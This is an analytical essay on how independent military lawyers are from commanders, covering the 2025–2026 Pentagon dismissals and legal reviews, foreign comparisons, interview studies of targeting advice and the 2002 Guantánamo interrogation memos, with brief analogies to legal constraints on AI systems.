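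Performance evaluations make military lawyers less independent of their commanders. In the Army, a staff judge advocate is usually evaluated by the commander or the chief of staff, whose plans the lawyer reviews. Title 10 does not forbid this. The Army reduces the effect by promoting its lawyers through separate boards, and judge advocates can be assigned only on the Judge Advocate General's recommendation. Marine Corps lawyers, by contrast, compete for promotion with infantry officers and pilots. US military lawyers therefore have only part of the career protection that the theory of compliance staff calls for.

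Under the Army's rules of professional conduct, its lawyers' client is the Department of the Army, acting through its authorised officials, and not the commander. If a commander plans something unlawful, the lawyer can therefore urge the commander to reconsider, suggest a second legal opinion and finally take the matter up the technical chain without betraying a client. According to the primer by the Standing Committee on Law and National Security, judge advocates also swear an oath to the Constitution rather than to a service or a command.

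The primer also qualifies the saying that judge advocates advise and commanders decide. Commanders decide only "as between lawfully available options", and hearing legal advice does not give them the right to choose an unlawful one. But a lawyer who sees a commander choose an unlawful option can only report it. An AI in a layered design would need a similar rule about its principal, because serving an institution is different from obeying whichever official is instructing it.

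### The order and dismissals of February 2025

On 18 February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215. Most of it concerns White House control over regulatory agencies, but section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary interpretation of the law as the government's position without permission. The order partly confirmed existing practice, because the Office of Legal Counsel, which works under the attorney general, already issued binding opinions, but it also covers the president's own opinions.

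It is disputable whether section 7 binds judge advocates directly. The order defines "employees" using a civil service statute that, on an ordinary reading, excludes uniformed officers. A judge advocate who privately tells a commander that a binding opinion is wrong also arguably does not present that view as the government's position. But the order does cover the department's civilian lawyers, and a judge advocate who contradicts the attorney general can offer a commander little protection.

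A lawyer who faithfully applies a mistaken legal opinion will approve an unlawful act even if no one in the Defense Department interferes. An AI with a legal side-constraint would have the same weakness. If its principal also supplies the binding interpretation of the law, the constraint stops only acts that the principal's lawyers have not approved.

Three days after the order, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he was replacing the services' top lawyers. Accounts differ on how many he dismissed. Protect Democracy reports two dismissals, of the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force, and says an acting successor already held the Navy post after an early retirement. Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026) reports three, and adds that Hegseth commissioned his personal lawyer into the Navy's legal corps the following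 month.

The dismissed Judge Advocates General influenced strikes only indirectly, so their removal took no one out of a targeting cell. But Judge Advocates General direct the legal corps and help decide who gets which post, so an ambitious captain in an operations centre has reason to notice what happens to them. Protect Democracy argues that the dismissals will lead lawyers to withhold their objections. The prediction is reasonable, but the group offers no measurement of this effect.

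The choice of successors also changed the posts. Two-star judge advocates from the National Guard took over in the Army and the Air Force, and in August 2025 a two-star Marine general took on the duties of the Navy post. According to *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026), every previous Air Force Judge Advocate General had risen through the active-duty legal corps. An outsider might be less attached to the corps' habits, which Hegseth's supporters could see as an advantage, but would also have fewer allies there when resisting a secretary.

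Congress responded in the 2026 defence act by requiring the defence secretary to notify it of any removal of a Judge Advocate General, and to give a reason, within five days after the removal takes effect. The rule makes an unexplained dismissal harder, but it does not require a good reason, and the officer has already left by the time Congress is notified.

The rule also does not cover lawyers who leave early by choice. In July, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reported that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was retiring nearly a year before the end of his term. ProPublica, the publisher, described his departure as part of an "exodus" of senior officers and lawyers. Widmar said he was leaving for personal reasons, as the job had kept him away from his wife for two years. Many officers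 retire for such reasons, so his departure by itself is weak evidence of political pressure.

### The reviews of 2026

On 11 March 2026, Hegseth ordered the services to review how they divide legal work. In the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), he complained of duplicated effort, unclear lines of responsibility and judge advocates doing work that civilians could do. As a result, he wrote, too few judge advocates were available to support combat. In an accompanying video, he said this had gone on for more than 20 years and that the legal offices needed a "hard reset" (Olay, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*, 2026).

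The memo recommends that judge advocates handle military justice, military personnel law and operational law, including the law of armed conflict. The services' civilian general counsels would handle contracts, property, civilian personnel and lawsuits in federal court. Each side would coordinate with the other and issue "dispositive" opinions, which settle the question, in its own field. A few subjects, such as privacy and freedom of information, could be shared.

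On paper, this strengthens judge advocates in the field that matters most for strikes. The memo also requires every recommendation to preserve their statutory independence, and it allows a service secretary to once again recommend a Judge Advocate General for three-star rank. A commander short of operational lawyers could reasonably welcome the change.

One provision of the memo calls for the rating chains, the officials who evaluate each lawyer, to reflect that either the general counsels or the Judge Advocates General control how lawyers do their legal work. The services could use this to shift evaluations from commanders to senior lawyers, in line with the theory of compliance staff. A lawyer could then become freer to disagree with a brigade commander. But the shift would also tie lawyers' careers more closely to a Judge Advocate General whom the defence secretary has shown he can replace,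 which could make it harder for them to disagree with the secretary.

Removing duplication can also let more unlawful plans through. Suppose two lawyers in separate offices each catch 80% of unlawful plans. If they make mistakes independently, only 4% of the plans will get past both (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20% for a single lawyer. Real lawyers trained on the same manuals will share some mistakes, so the benefit of a second opinion is smaller than this. Still, the overlap may be a useful check, and the memo gives no figures for what it costs.

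Critics distrusted the purpose of the review more than its list of tasks. Military lawyers and other experts told Defense One (2026) that the review could gut legal oversight of the administration, and they questioned its timing during a war with Iran. Some legal experts quoted by Federal News Network (2026) expected the department to use it to reduce the number of lawyers. Hegseth had described his wider aim as a move from "tepid legality" to "maximum lethality".

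The department's decisions also undercut its complaint about a shortage. In August 2025 Hegseth authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges, equal to about 12% of the roughly 5,000 judge advocates on active duty. The department lent dozens more to federal prosecutors' offices. In February 2026 a judge in Minnesota held one of them in contempt over the government's failure to obey court orders. This lawyer had never practised in federal court and had received nearly 130 cases in a month. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill ordered Congress's watchdog to study how such assignments affect morale and readiness, according to *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* (Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026).

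The services had 45 days, until 25 April, to report through the department's general counsel, and six months from the memo to complete any changes. A source told Defense One that at least one service submitted its plan in April. After the deadline, Just Security noted that the department had not published any results or indicated that the public could comment on them.

Hegseth then began a second review. In a memo of 8 May, he set up a panel to examine the whole military legal system, and he announced it in a video three days later. The panel is meant to operate continuously, deliver interim reports and drive "immediate reforms", with no final report. Hegseth wrote that he wanted to support advice that upholds the law while allowing "decisive action", not to diminish the role of legal experts. A department spokesperson told Defense One that this memo differed from the March one, but would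 not explain how or describe the March findings.

The panel answers to the department it examines. It is convened by Earl Matthews, the department's general counsel, who had promised the Senate that he would respect the independence of military lawyers. An earlier body, the Military Justice Review Panel, reported to Congress. According to Military Times (2026), it had 13 independent members and delivered a 238-page review in late 2024, before Hegseth disbanded it. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Defense One that Hegseth was taking oversight away from Congress. The charge is fair for courts-martial, since the old panel studied the military criminal code. But that panel did not oversee advice on strikes, so disbanding it did not directly reduce oversight of that advice.

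The outcome was still unclear in late 2026. On 4 November, almost six months after Hegseth had announced the panel, the department published a news article whose headline, as reproduced by Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026), called the review "forthcoming". The headline could refer to the panel's work or to another review. Criticism continued later that month, when Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin (2026) argued in *How Hegseth’s Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military* that his efforts to align the forces with his own views threatened national security.

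Meanwhile the new Air Force Judge Advocate General, Major General Christopher Eason, had withdrawn 55 years of his office's policy memos and legal opinions, effective 1 September 2026. Headquarters had written the opinions to answer questions from lawyers in the field on subjects such as promotions, discharges, complaints against commanders and religious accommodation. An Air Force spokesman told Savage that many of the opinions cited obsolete rules, that the office had published none since 2021 and that lawyers could still use them as "persuasive" authority. Under the stricter terms of the internal announcement of 8 October, lawyers could use the opinions only for history and background, and could not cite or rely on them when advising commanders.

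The practical effect may be small. Savage's contacts said that nobody had ever considered the opinions binding beyond their own facts, and few seem to have concerned targeting. But old opinions can help a junior lawyer who has to give a commander unwelcome advice, because the lawyer can point to an answer that headquarters gave years ago under different leaders. Eason's lawyers must now base formal advice on statutes, executive orders and current department publications, and the administration in office writes the last two.

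### Israel, Germany and the United Kingdom

Israel separates its military lawyers from commanders more fully. The lawyers serve in a corps under the Military Advocate General, not under the commanders they advise. The Military Advocate General ranks below the chief of the general staff in military matters but takes guidance on legal questions from the civilian Attorney General, whose opinions bind the government. This gives institutional backing to the practical veto that Dinstein describes, because a commander who rejects the lawyers' advice also challenges the state's chief legal officer.

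The arrangement has its own conflict of interest, because the Military Advocate General heads the lawyers who advise on strikes and also decides whether to open criminal investigations into those strikes. The Advocate General may therefore have to judge whether a strike approved by a subordinate was a crime. The system also depends on the Attorney General being secure in office. In August 2025 the Israeli government voted to dismiss Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara, but the Supreme Court suspended the decision.

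The legal advisers of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, are civil servants attached to military commands, although they wear uniform and take on temporary military status when they deploy abroad. Germany's 1992 manual on the law of armed conflict gave each adviser direct access to the commander. The commander could give the adviser orders only on general service matters, such as when to attend a meeting, while instructions on legal questions came solely through the legal chain. Advisers also make their careers in the ministry's civil service, where a commander's displeasure counts for less. But a civilian who has not made a career in the forces may find it harder to win the trust that brings a lawyer into informal discussions, where some of the most important decisions take shape.

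The United Kingdom's system is closer to that of the United States. Each service has uniformed lawyers who work for a commander and take professional supervision from the head of their service's legal branch. They are also solicitors or barristers, so a civilian professional regulator can discipline them. The Attorney General, a government minister, answers the most important legal questions.

In March 2003 the head of the British forces, Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, demanded a clear assurance that invading Iraq would be lawful, and the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, gave it. A week earlier Goldsmith had advised the prime minister that the safest legal course would be to obtain another United Nations resolution. Boyce was right to ask, but the assurance he received was much simpler than Goldsmith's advice to the prime minister.

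Among these four countries, Germany and Israel give the field commander the least influence over the lawyer's legal conclusions. None of the four fully protects the lawyer from the government, because each legal chain eventually reaches someone whom politicians appoint or can try to remove. Stronger protection at that level would also have a drawback, since Sulmasy and Yoo could fairly ask who such a lawyer would answer to.

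### Rules and practice

Legal advisers sometimes give candid advice even when they have little formal protection. In 2003 a deputy Judge Advocate General of the Air Force wrote memos against the interrogation policy that Savage, in an earlier book quoted by Protect Democracy, called "vehemently argued". Congress had not yet banned interference with such advice, and the statute's text allowed the president to dismiss a Judge Advocate General at any time. Something other than the law, perhaps professional habit or personal conviction, made that lawyer speak up.

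By 2026 the ban had been in force for more than twenty years, yet Lepper told Defense One that serving judge advocates said nobody was asking for their views on the legal opinions behind operations such as the war with Iran and the strikes on suspected drug boats. They said most of those opinions came from the Office of Legal Counsel, and that judge advocates then had to implement them. This is second-hand testimony from a critic of the administration, but if it is accurate, officials could have bypassed judge advocates without breaking the ban.

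Even where commanders consult their lawyers, the rules show little about how often the lawyers object or how the commanders respond. Two brigades can have the same statute, technical chain and evaluation form, yet the lawyer in one might object to a plan every week and get it changed, while the lawyer in the other might have stopped objecting because of one bad evaluation.

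## What military lawyers and commanders say in interviews

Records of targeting decisions are usually classified, so researchers studying how lawyers and commanders deal with each other have mostly relied on interviews. Interviewees describe lawyers with considerable influence over strikes planned in advance and much less over fast ones. They also describe commanders who want more from a lawyer than a statement of the law.

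### Whom the researchers asked

Laura Dickinson tested the theory of compliance staff in a 2010 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, using interviews with US judge advocates who had served in Iraq. She links effective advice to lawyers who work alongside the troops, believe in the rules, answer to their own legal hierarchy and have the commander's support. Her interviewees all served in a force that has these features to some degree, so their accounts cannot show how commanders would behave in a force that lacked them.

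Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel for *The War Lawyers*, a 2020 book on US and Israeli targeting. He summarised the findings in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021). Jones met lawyers on bases, in cafes and in their homes and gardens, where some may have spoken more freely than in an office. However, lawyers who agree to talk to an academic critic of their work may not be typical.

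Two other researchers studied Israel's International Law Department, the branch of the Military Advocate General's corps that advises on operations. Amichai Cohen's *Submission to the International Commission of Inquiry* (2015), written for a United Nations inquiry into the 2014 Gaza war, drew on interviews with lawyers who had served in the corps. Cohen argued that a state that takes legal advice and investigates its own conduct needs less outside intervention, an argument that is stronger if the lawyers are powerful. He also told the inquiry that he knew nothing about specific events in that war. Craig's *The Struggle for Legitimacy* (2011), a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, relied heavily on reserve and retired officers of the department, though security restrictions limited what they could say.

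These studies share some sources, so when two accounts agree, the same person may be speaking in both. Jones and Craig both interviewed Daniel Reisner, who headed the International Law Department from 1995 to 2004. Some of the most memorable lines in Jones's articles, such as a lawyer's description of himself as "the judge" and the commander as "the jury and executioner", come from an essay that a US Army lawyer had already published, Liddick's *No Legal Objection, Per Se* (2021).

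### Getting into the room

During the Vietnam War, the US military literally locked its lawyers out of the rooms where officers chose air targets. By the time Jones did his research, lawyers worked around the clock in the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, and one told him of advising on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone. Israel made a similar change later and more quickly. According to Cohen, in the 1990s no lawyer from the International Law Department gave advice during an operation. In the Gaza war of 2008–09, the department's lawyers worked in divisional headquarters and regularly attended the meetings that decided on planned attacks.

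Lawyers' access still depends heavily on the commander. In the 1991 Gulf War, a prominent air force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell over what Jones calls a clash of personalities. Some commanders keep a lawyer beside them day and night, while others prefer to reach one by pager. Lawyers told Jones that they had to fit in, introduce themselves to the different specialists and ask to attend meetings they hadn't been invited to.

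Many failures to consult the lawyer are accidental. The lawyer may be at the gym, in the shower or on the far side of the base when the decision comes up, or several operations may be running at once. At Al Udeid, the lawyers' sleeping quarters were too far from the operations floor, so the base moved the quarters to within a few minutes' walk. An AI built into the targeting software would not be away from the operations floor, but a commander who did not want its opinion could still make the decision outside the software.

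Independence can make access harder. Israeli lawyers join a unit only for the length of an operation and do not answer to its commander. They told Cohen that local commanders distrusted them as strangers. American lawyers who live with a unit risk losing their independence instead. Liddick, who advised a special operations task force, writes that some colleagues still saw the lawyer as an obstructive outsider, and that he had to work hard to win them over without just going along with what they wanted.

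Lawyers are scarcest near the fighting. Jones found that they are not always available at tactical and forward levels of command, and even where they are, there may be no time to ask them. His doctoral dissertation, *The war lawyers*, calls their part in time-sensitive targeting "extremely limited and sometimes non-existent". *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* (Maurer 2025) argues that institutional obstacles prevent lawyers in tactical units from protecting against misuse of the military. *Legal advice and United States aerial targeting operations* (Jones 2022) concludes that legal advice is far less widespread than some writers have suggested.

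This gap matters because fast strikes are the normal kind. Jones reports that about 85% of targets in the US-led campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, were dynamic. As an illustration, suppose that legal advice stops 90% of unlawful plans in deliberate targeting but only 50% in dynamic targeting, and that unlawful plans are equally common in both. The overall share stopped is then

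(0.15 × 0.9) + (0.85 × 0.5) = 0.56

Perfect review of deliberate strikes would raise the overall rate to only 57.5%, while raising the rate for dynamic strikes from 50% to 60% would bring it to 64.5%. So when an armed force describes how carefully its lawyers review deliberate strikes, it is describing the part of the system that affects the overall rate least.

Many dynamic strikes went through a cell with a lawyer in it, so the 85% figure does not mean that 85% of targets escaped legal review. Law can also influence a strike when no lawyer is present, as Jones (2021) points out in *In good faith*. Armed forces have built legal rules into their training and targeting procedures, often with their lawyers' help. A pilot trained to ask whether anyone has identified the target, for example, is asking a question that a lawyer would ask.

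### The facts and the question

Lawyers who advise on strikes depend on facts that other people supply. Lawyers told Jones they were "fact happy" about planned targets, meaning they trusted the intelligence, but they often acknowledged serious gaps in it for dynamic targets. Even intelligence that lawyers trust can be wrong. Jones interviewed Basim Razzo, the only survivor of a 2015 strike on two family homes in Mosul, which the US military had mistaken for an Islamic State compound where car bombs were made. A lawyer who accepted that description would have considered the homes an obvious military objective.

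The way commanders ask for legal advice can also limit what lawyers can tell them. In Baghdad, the commander of a special operations task force authorised many thousands of strikes against Islamic State. He needed approval from judge advocates, air controllers and others, who each held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. When all the paddles showed green, he authorised the strike. "Sometimes it took seconds," a military official who had worked there told Jones.

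The paddles at least made sure that someone asked the lawyer, and they gave the lawyer something close to a veto. But a lawyer could not use a paddle to approve a strike on condition that the aircraft wait until a cyclist had passed. The lawyer had only seconds to answer, which left little chance to ask how old the intelligence was or who had supplied it. Everyone in the room could also see who was holding up the strike.

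Israeli commanders also ask for a yes or no answer. Cohen explains that a lawyer writing in advance about a planned operation can leave some points open, but a lawyer asked whether the air force can bomb a particular building usually cannot. Some lawyers rejected the idea that a lawyer should approve targets at all, while others in the same department were quite sure that this was their job.

In *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024), Jones retells a story from Reisner about a targeting question in the early 2000s. Israeli officers had learned that Hamas was interrogating one of their informants, and they wanted to kill the interrogators before the informant gave anything away. They did not know who was in the buildings next door. They asked Reisner whether they could strike, and he lectured them on the difference between advising and deciding. He then in effect approved the strike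 by remarking that the place was presumably empty, since people there dried their clothes outdoors in summer and there was no washing on the lines.

Jones considers this reasoning spurious, and Levin, who interviewed him, wondered whether it simply wasn't washing day. Reisner was answering a question of fact that the intelligence officers had been unable to answer, and Huntley warns against substituting a lawyer's opinion for an expert's in this way. Lawyers have no special knowledge of laundry, but officers who wanted permission had a reason to treat a lawyer's guess as better than anyone else's. The story is Reisner's own, told years later, but it is somewhat more believable than the accounts in which lawyers describe their successes because it isn't a boast.

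### Finding a way to say yes

Lawyers rarely describe their work as a choice between approval and refusal. Cohen, an officer who writes about judge advocates' careers, says US Army commanders generally want to take risks and expect their lawyers to show them a legal path, even a grey one. Liddick felt the same pressure and writes that "no one wanted to hear 'no.'"

Efrony, a former Israeli Military Advocate General, argues that an adviser should look for creative interpretations that let the commander carry out the plan lawfully, rather than rejecting every option that seems unlawful at first sight or automatically approving whatever the military proposes. He writes that this sometimes means constructing legal arguments to justify the plan and sometimes means suggesting changes to it.

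The two methods affect the people near the target very differently. A lawyer who persuades the staff to strike at night with a smaller bomb may reduce the number of deaths, while one who finds a better argument for the original strike leaves that number unchanged. A lawyer could honestly describe either as helping the commander stay within the law, so an interviewer has to ask what changed in the plan.

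Liddick's essay describes giving legal advice under this pressure. At about five one morning his pager woke him, and he learned the task force had lost one of its men. Around four hours later, a screen in the operations centre showed three people, two of them on bicycles and one who might have been a boy. The task force believed they had taken part in the firefight or at least sympathised with those who did. About twenty people were watching Liddick when the commander asked if he had any issues. He was uneasy and wanted to wait, but he answered "No legal objection" because he had none "per se".

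He writes that he will never know for certain whether the three deserved to die. The memories that stay with him include a child running into view from a courtyard and a man holding a child's lifeless body. He asks himself whether he could have prevented innocent deaths by speaking up or insisting on something different.

By Liddick's account, the commander consulted him and he saw the same pictures as everyone else. But he did not voice his doubt, and the commander could not tell from "no legal objection" how close the judgment had been. Liddick treats the doubt largely as a moral intuition, but part of it seems to have been legal. Sympathy with an enemy does not make a civilian a lawful target, so it mattered whether these three had fought or merely approved of the fighting. A lawyer who was unsure could have asked what connected them to the firefight, or whether the drone could follow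 them for longer.

An officer Liddick admired once advised him to give only legal advice, because a commander who would ignore another officer's misgivings might hesitate if they came from the lawyer. This advice helps keep lawyers from presenting their policy preferences as law, but it also gives an uneasy lawyer a respectable reason to keep quiet. Other lawyers told Jones that people tell them to "stay in their lane" when their advice is unwelcome.

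Some Israeli lawyers are much blunter, and admitted to Cohen that they had threatened commanders with prosecution if the commanders went ahead with a particular plan. The threat is credible because the lawyers' own corps decides whom to prosecute.

### Whether commanders listen

In the clearest failure in Jones's research, a commander in Afghanistan ordered a strike on a convoy against legal advice. The legal adviser had objected that nobody had positively identified the target and that children were present, and he told Jones he had made it "crystal clear" that the strike should not go ahead. The vehicles were carrying civilians who were taking no part in the fighting.

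The first four steps of the five-step test were met. The commander had a lawyer's advice, the facts were good enough, and the lawyer drew the correct conclusion and said so. The process failed only at the last step. The account comes from the lawyer, who had an interest in remembering the advice as clear, and the commander might describe the conversation differently. But the reported objection was specific, and what the convoy was carrying supports it.

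Israeli lawyers consistently told Cohen that if a commander decided to ignore their advice, they or their superiors could always get a more senior commander to countermand the decision. Cohen concludes that they have a de facto veto, even though some former members of the department insisted that their role should be advisory. Reisner had made a similar claim in public in 2007, when Human Rights Watch presented a report accusing Israel of disproportionate killing in Lebanon. He said that lawyers had vetted every air force target in the previous year's war and that the military called off any operation the lawyers found unlawful, no matter how late.

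Reisner was defending the military against an accusation, and he may have overstated his own influence when he said "always". However, Craig, who was not defending the system, also concludes that the lawyers had gained a veto. But his case studies led him to believe that up to 2011 they had used their position to empower the military. The law on fighting armed groups can be read in several ways, and the department tended to supply the readings its employers needed. A veto does little to protect civilians if the lawyer who holds it interprets the law permissively enough.

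The Winograd Commission worried that these lawyers would inhibit soldiers and take over responsibility from commanders, and it wanted their growing role curbed. Yet Craig notes that it found no evidence that they had caused adverse military outcomes in the 2006 war. This counts against the theory that lawyers obstruct operations, at least in that war, since the commission was trying to explain why the military had performed badly and one influential member was highly critical of the lawyers' involvement. It fits either of the other theories, because lawyers would have done little military harm whether they restrained only unlawful attacks or approved nearly everything.

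Commanders' own views are much harder to find. In *Inside the Kill Chain*, Jones says that he asked ten US commanders who was responsible for a targeting operation. Eight said the lawyer, and two said the responsibility was shared. The military lawyers he asked gave the answer found in US doctrine, that they advise and the commander decides, but none of the ten commanders did. The sample is tiny, and Jones was recalling the figures in conversation.

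If the lawyer answers only the narrow legal question and leaves the decision to the commander, but the commander treats that answer as the decision, nobody may feel responsible for resolving a doubt. One lawyer told Jones he felt more like a chaplain, because commanders so often came to him for absolution. Another said his support was a vital part of getting people to kill others on behalf of the state. Menachem Mazuz, then Israel's attorney general, told the Winograd Commission that he had always expected politicians and officers to apply the legal standards themselves, but that they demanded concrete answers from the lawyers and would not take responsibility.

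This is good evidence that legal approval comforts commanders, as Kennedy's theory predicts. It is weaker evidence that approval leads them to order strikes they would otherwise have called off, because a commander who has already decided to strike may also want absolution. To separate the two, a researcher would need cases in which a commander was about to call off a strike until the lawyer approved it. Jones reports that after Vietnam, US lawyers often had to tell commanders that actions they had assumed were forbidden were lawful. He also found that lawyers both constrain and enable violence, but he does not claim to know which they do more.

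Senior officers who praise their lawyers in public use similar language. Deptula (2023), a retired general who helped run the opening air campaign in Afghanistan, called judge advocates "indispensable" at a conference on national security law. Votel (2026), a former head of US Central Command, said that independent legal advice "enables operations" and does not constrain military action. He was responding to civilian leaders' claims that lawyers had hampered the armed forces, according to CERL's *Former CENTCOM commander speaks about importance of staff judge advocates* (2026). Votel sits on the board of CERL, a centre for ethics and law.

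Votel was speaking at an awards dinner for military lawyers, where criticism would have been surprising. His experience counts against the charge that lawyers obstruct operations, since he commanded large ones. But Kennedy could cite the same remark to support his own argument, because he worries about legal advice that enables operations. Neither general's praise shows how often he dropped a plan because a lawyer told him to.

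### How often advice changes a decision

None of these studies measures how often legal advice stops or changes an operation. The lawyer who advised on more than 1,000 operations might have stopped two of them or two hundred, and might have changed the weapon or the timing in many more. A useful log would record each plan before the lawyer saw it, the advice, and the plan the commander approved. It would also have to include lawful strikes that commanders dropped on legal advice.

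Comparing units would be difficult even with such a log. A commander who keeps a lawyer close by day and night is probably more careful in other ways than one who prefers to page the lawyer, so a lower rate of civilian deaths under the first commander would not show what the lawyer contributed. The move of the lawyers' quarters at Al Udeid would allow a fairer comparison because it brought lawyers closer to the operations floor whatever their commanders thought of them. If the air force released its records, researchers could check whether the move affected strikes, provided nothing else important changed at the same time.

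Interviews also tend to miss cases in which a commander hid an unlawful plan from the lawyer, where evidence matters most for the five-step test. The lawyer in the convoy case knew he had been overruled and could describe it. A lawyer who never learned of a plan cannot report it, and may have served a whole tour believing that the staff brought everything to the legal office. Commanders know about such cases but have little reason to volunteer them to a visiting academic. Finding them usually takes an investigator who can demand documents and question witnesses.

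## What official inquiries found about legal advice on detention

Two inquiries into the abuse of prisoners had powers that academic interviewers lack. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry Into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) drew on more than 200,000 pages of documents, over 70 interviews and subpoenaed testimony. In *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, Levin (2009), the committee's chairman, called the report a condemnation of the Bush administration's interrogation policies. In Britain, the retired appeal judge Sir William Gage led a public inquiry into the death of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi, in British custody in September 2003.

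Both inquiries began with abuse that was already public. They can establish who gave which advice, when, and what happened to it, but not how often legal advice fails. When a commander drops a plan after talking to a lawyer, there is no inquiry to record it.

### The memo from Guantánamo

The dispute in the United States concerned methods taken from a course that prepares American troops for capture. The course exposes them to abuses that earlier enemies inflicted on prisoners, such as stripping, hooding, sleep disruption and stress positions. In 2002, interrogators at the Guantánamo Bay prison wanted to use similar methods on detainees, and on 11 October their commander, Major General Michael Dunlavey, asked for permission to use 18 techniques in three categories. The mildest category included yelling and deception. The second included stress positions, forced nudity, 20-hour interrogations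 and the use of phobias such as fear of dogs. The third included threats of death, exposure to cold, and the use of a wet towel and dripping water to make the detainee feel he was suffocating.

Dunlavey's staff judge advocate, Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, attached a legal review that recommended approval. She reasoned that the Geneva Conventions did not protect these detainees, because the president had said so, and that the army's interrogation manual did not bind the interrogators, because it was based on the Conventions. She read the treaty against torture as forbidding only cruel treatment that the US Constitution already forbade. In her view, the Constitution allowed force that someone could plausibly think necessary for a legitimate government purpose, provided the interrogator did not act maliciously.

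That left the federal law against torture, which covers acts specifically intended to cause severe pain or prolonged mental harm. Beaver assumed that the interrogators would not inflict severe pain, and wrote that there was no evidence the techniques would cause lasting mental harm. She later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that she had done no research on the point. The camp's behavioural scientists, whose list supplied much of the request, had warned nine days before the date on her memo that harm might emerge months or even years after the techniques were used.

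Beaver did notice one legal problem. Some of the techniques would in themselves violate the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which makes assault a crime. She left those techniques in the plan and suggested that the interrogators get permission or immunity in advance. The Marine Corps replied that it knew of no authority that could give anyone permission to commit a crime. Despite the violation she had found, Beaver told the commander in her covering note that the proposals did not violate applicable federal law, although the Uniform Code is a federal law. She also recommended training for the interrogators and a further legal and medical review before they used the harsher methods.

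Her position helps to explain the result. By her account, she sent a draft to the staff judge advocate at Southern Command, the headquarters above Guantánamo, and told him she really needed help, but received no comments. She expected more senior lawyers to review whatever she wrote. She also said she had not seen the opinions on torture that the Office of Legal Counsel had issued that August, one of which counted physical pain as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. According to minutes, however, she attended a meeting on 2 October where a CIA lawyer explained the law in much the same way and added, "If the detainee dies you're doing it wrong."

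Dunlavey wrote that he had concluded from Beaver's analysis that the techniques were lawful. General James Hill, who ran Southern Command, forwarded the request to Washington but said the death threats particularly troubled him. He asked for lawyers at the Defense and Justice Departments to examine the third category.

### Four objections and a cancelled review

The Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the four services for their views, and they replied within about a week. The Air Force had serious concerns about the legality of many of the techniques and thought some could count as torture. The Army's lawyers said that the death threats and the wet towel appeared to be "clear violations" of the torture statute, and that stress positions and the use of phobias were inhumane. The Marine Corps warned that service members could face prosecution. The Navy agreed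 with developing new techniques but wanted a more detailed review first.

All four services asked for further legal review. Their lawyers had a few days to answer, so the request was natural, but it made their objections depend on a review that someone else could cancel.

Captain Jane Dalton, the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, began that review. She considered Beaver's analysis "woefully inadequate" but felt she owed the commander in the field a full answer. Her staff arranged a video conference with Guantánamo and others, and wrote in a draft memo that the plan was not legally sufficient. Then, according to Dalton, General Richard Myers, the chairman, came back from a meeting and told her that William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, wanted her to stop. Haynes was apparently worried that too many people would see the request and the services' comments.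 Dalton stopped the review, and later testified that nobody had ever told her to abandon one before.

Myers and Haynes told the Senate Armed Services Committee that they did not remember this, but neither disputed her account. Myers also acknowledged records showing that her work had ended. Congress later passed a law protecting the chairman's counsel from such interference.

On 27 November Haynes sent Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld a one-page memo recommending 15 of the 18 techniques. It did not mention the services' legal objections. When the committee asked Haynes what he had relied on, he could name only one written legal opinion, Beaver's. Rumsfeld approved the recommendation on 2 December and added a note in which he said he stood for eight to ten hours a day and asked why detainees could be made to stand for only four.

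Beaver said she was shocked to learn that her opinion had become the department's. She suspected that other lawyers had avoided writing anything so that nobody could link them to the decision. Her suspicion fits Haynes's office, which produced no legal analysis beyond his one page, but not the service lawyers, who had written a good deal. The committee called her review "profoundly in error" and Haynes's reliance on it deeply troubling. An official who wanted to approve the techniques needed only one favourable opinion, even when four others were unfavourable.

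It is harder to say whether the objections had any effect. Haynes held back the death threats, exposure to cold and the wet towel, which were among the techniques that had most alarmed the lawyers. But Hill also had doubts about that category of techniques, and Haynes testified that he did not know the services' memos existed, though he later said he was not sure. Dalton recalled that he knew of the services' concerns. She also said that, despite her earlier resistance, she and Myers were satisfied with the techniques on the final list.

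The unreliable recollections of Haynes and Beaver show why investigators prefer documents. In 2006 Haynes testified that he had not had a copy of the August opinion on torture when he made his recommendation. In April 2008 he said it was "very, very likely" that he had read it before making the recommendation, and two months later he could not remember when he first read it. Beaver recalled writing her memo over the Columbus Day weekend in 2002, but the memo is dated the day before that weekend began.

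### Mora's unsigned memo

Alberto Mora, the Navy's civilian general counsel, got the approval withdrawn. Nobody had consulted him about Guantánamo, and he learned of the approval by accident. As Mora (2004) explained in a memo to the Navy's inspector general, besides giving legal advice he had general oversight of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, some of whose agents worked at the camp. In mid-December the head of that service told him that investigators there were objecting to the treatment of detainees. Their chief psychologist showed him extracts from interrogation logs.

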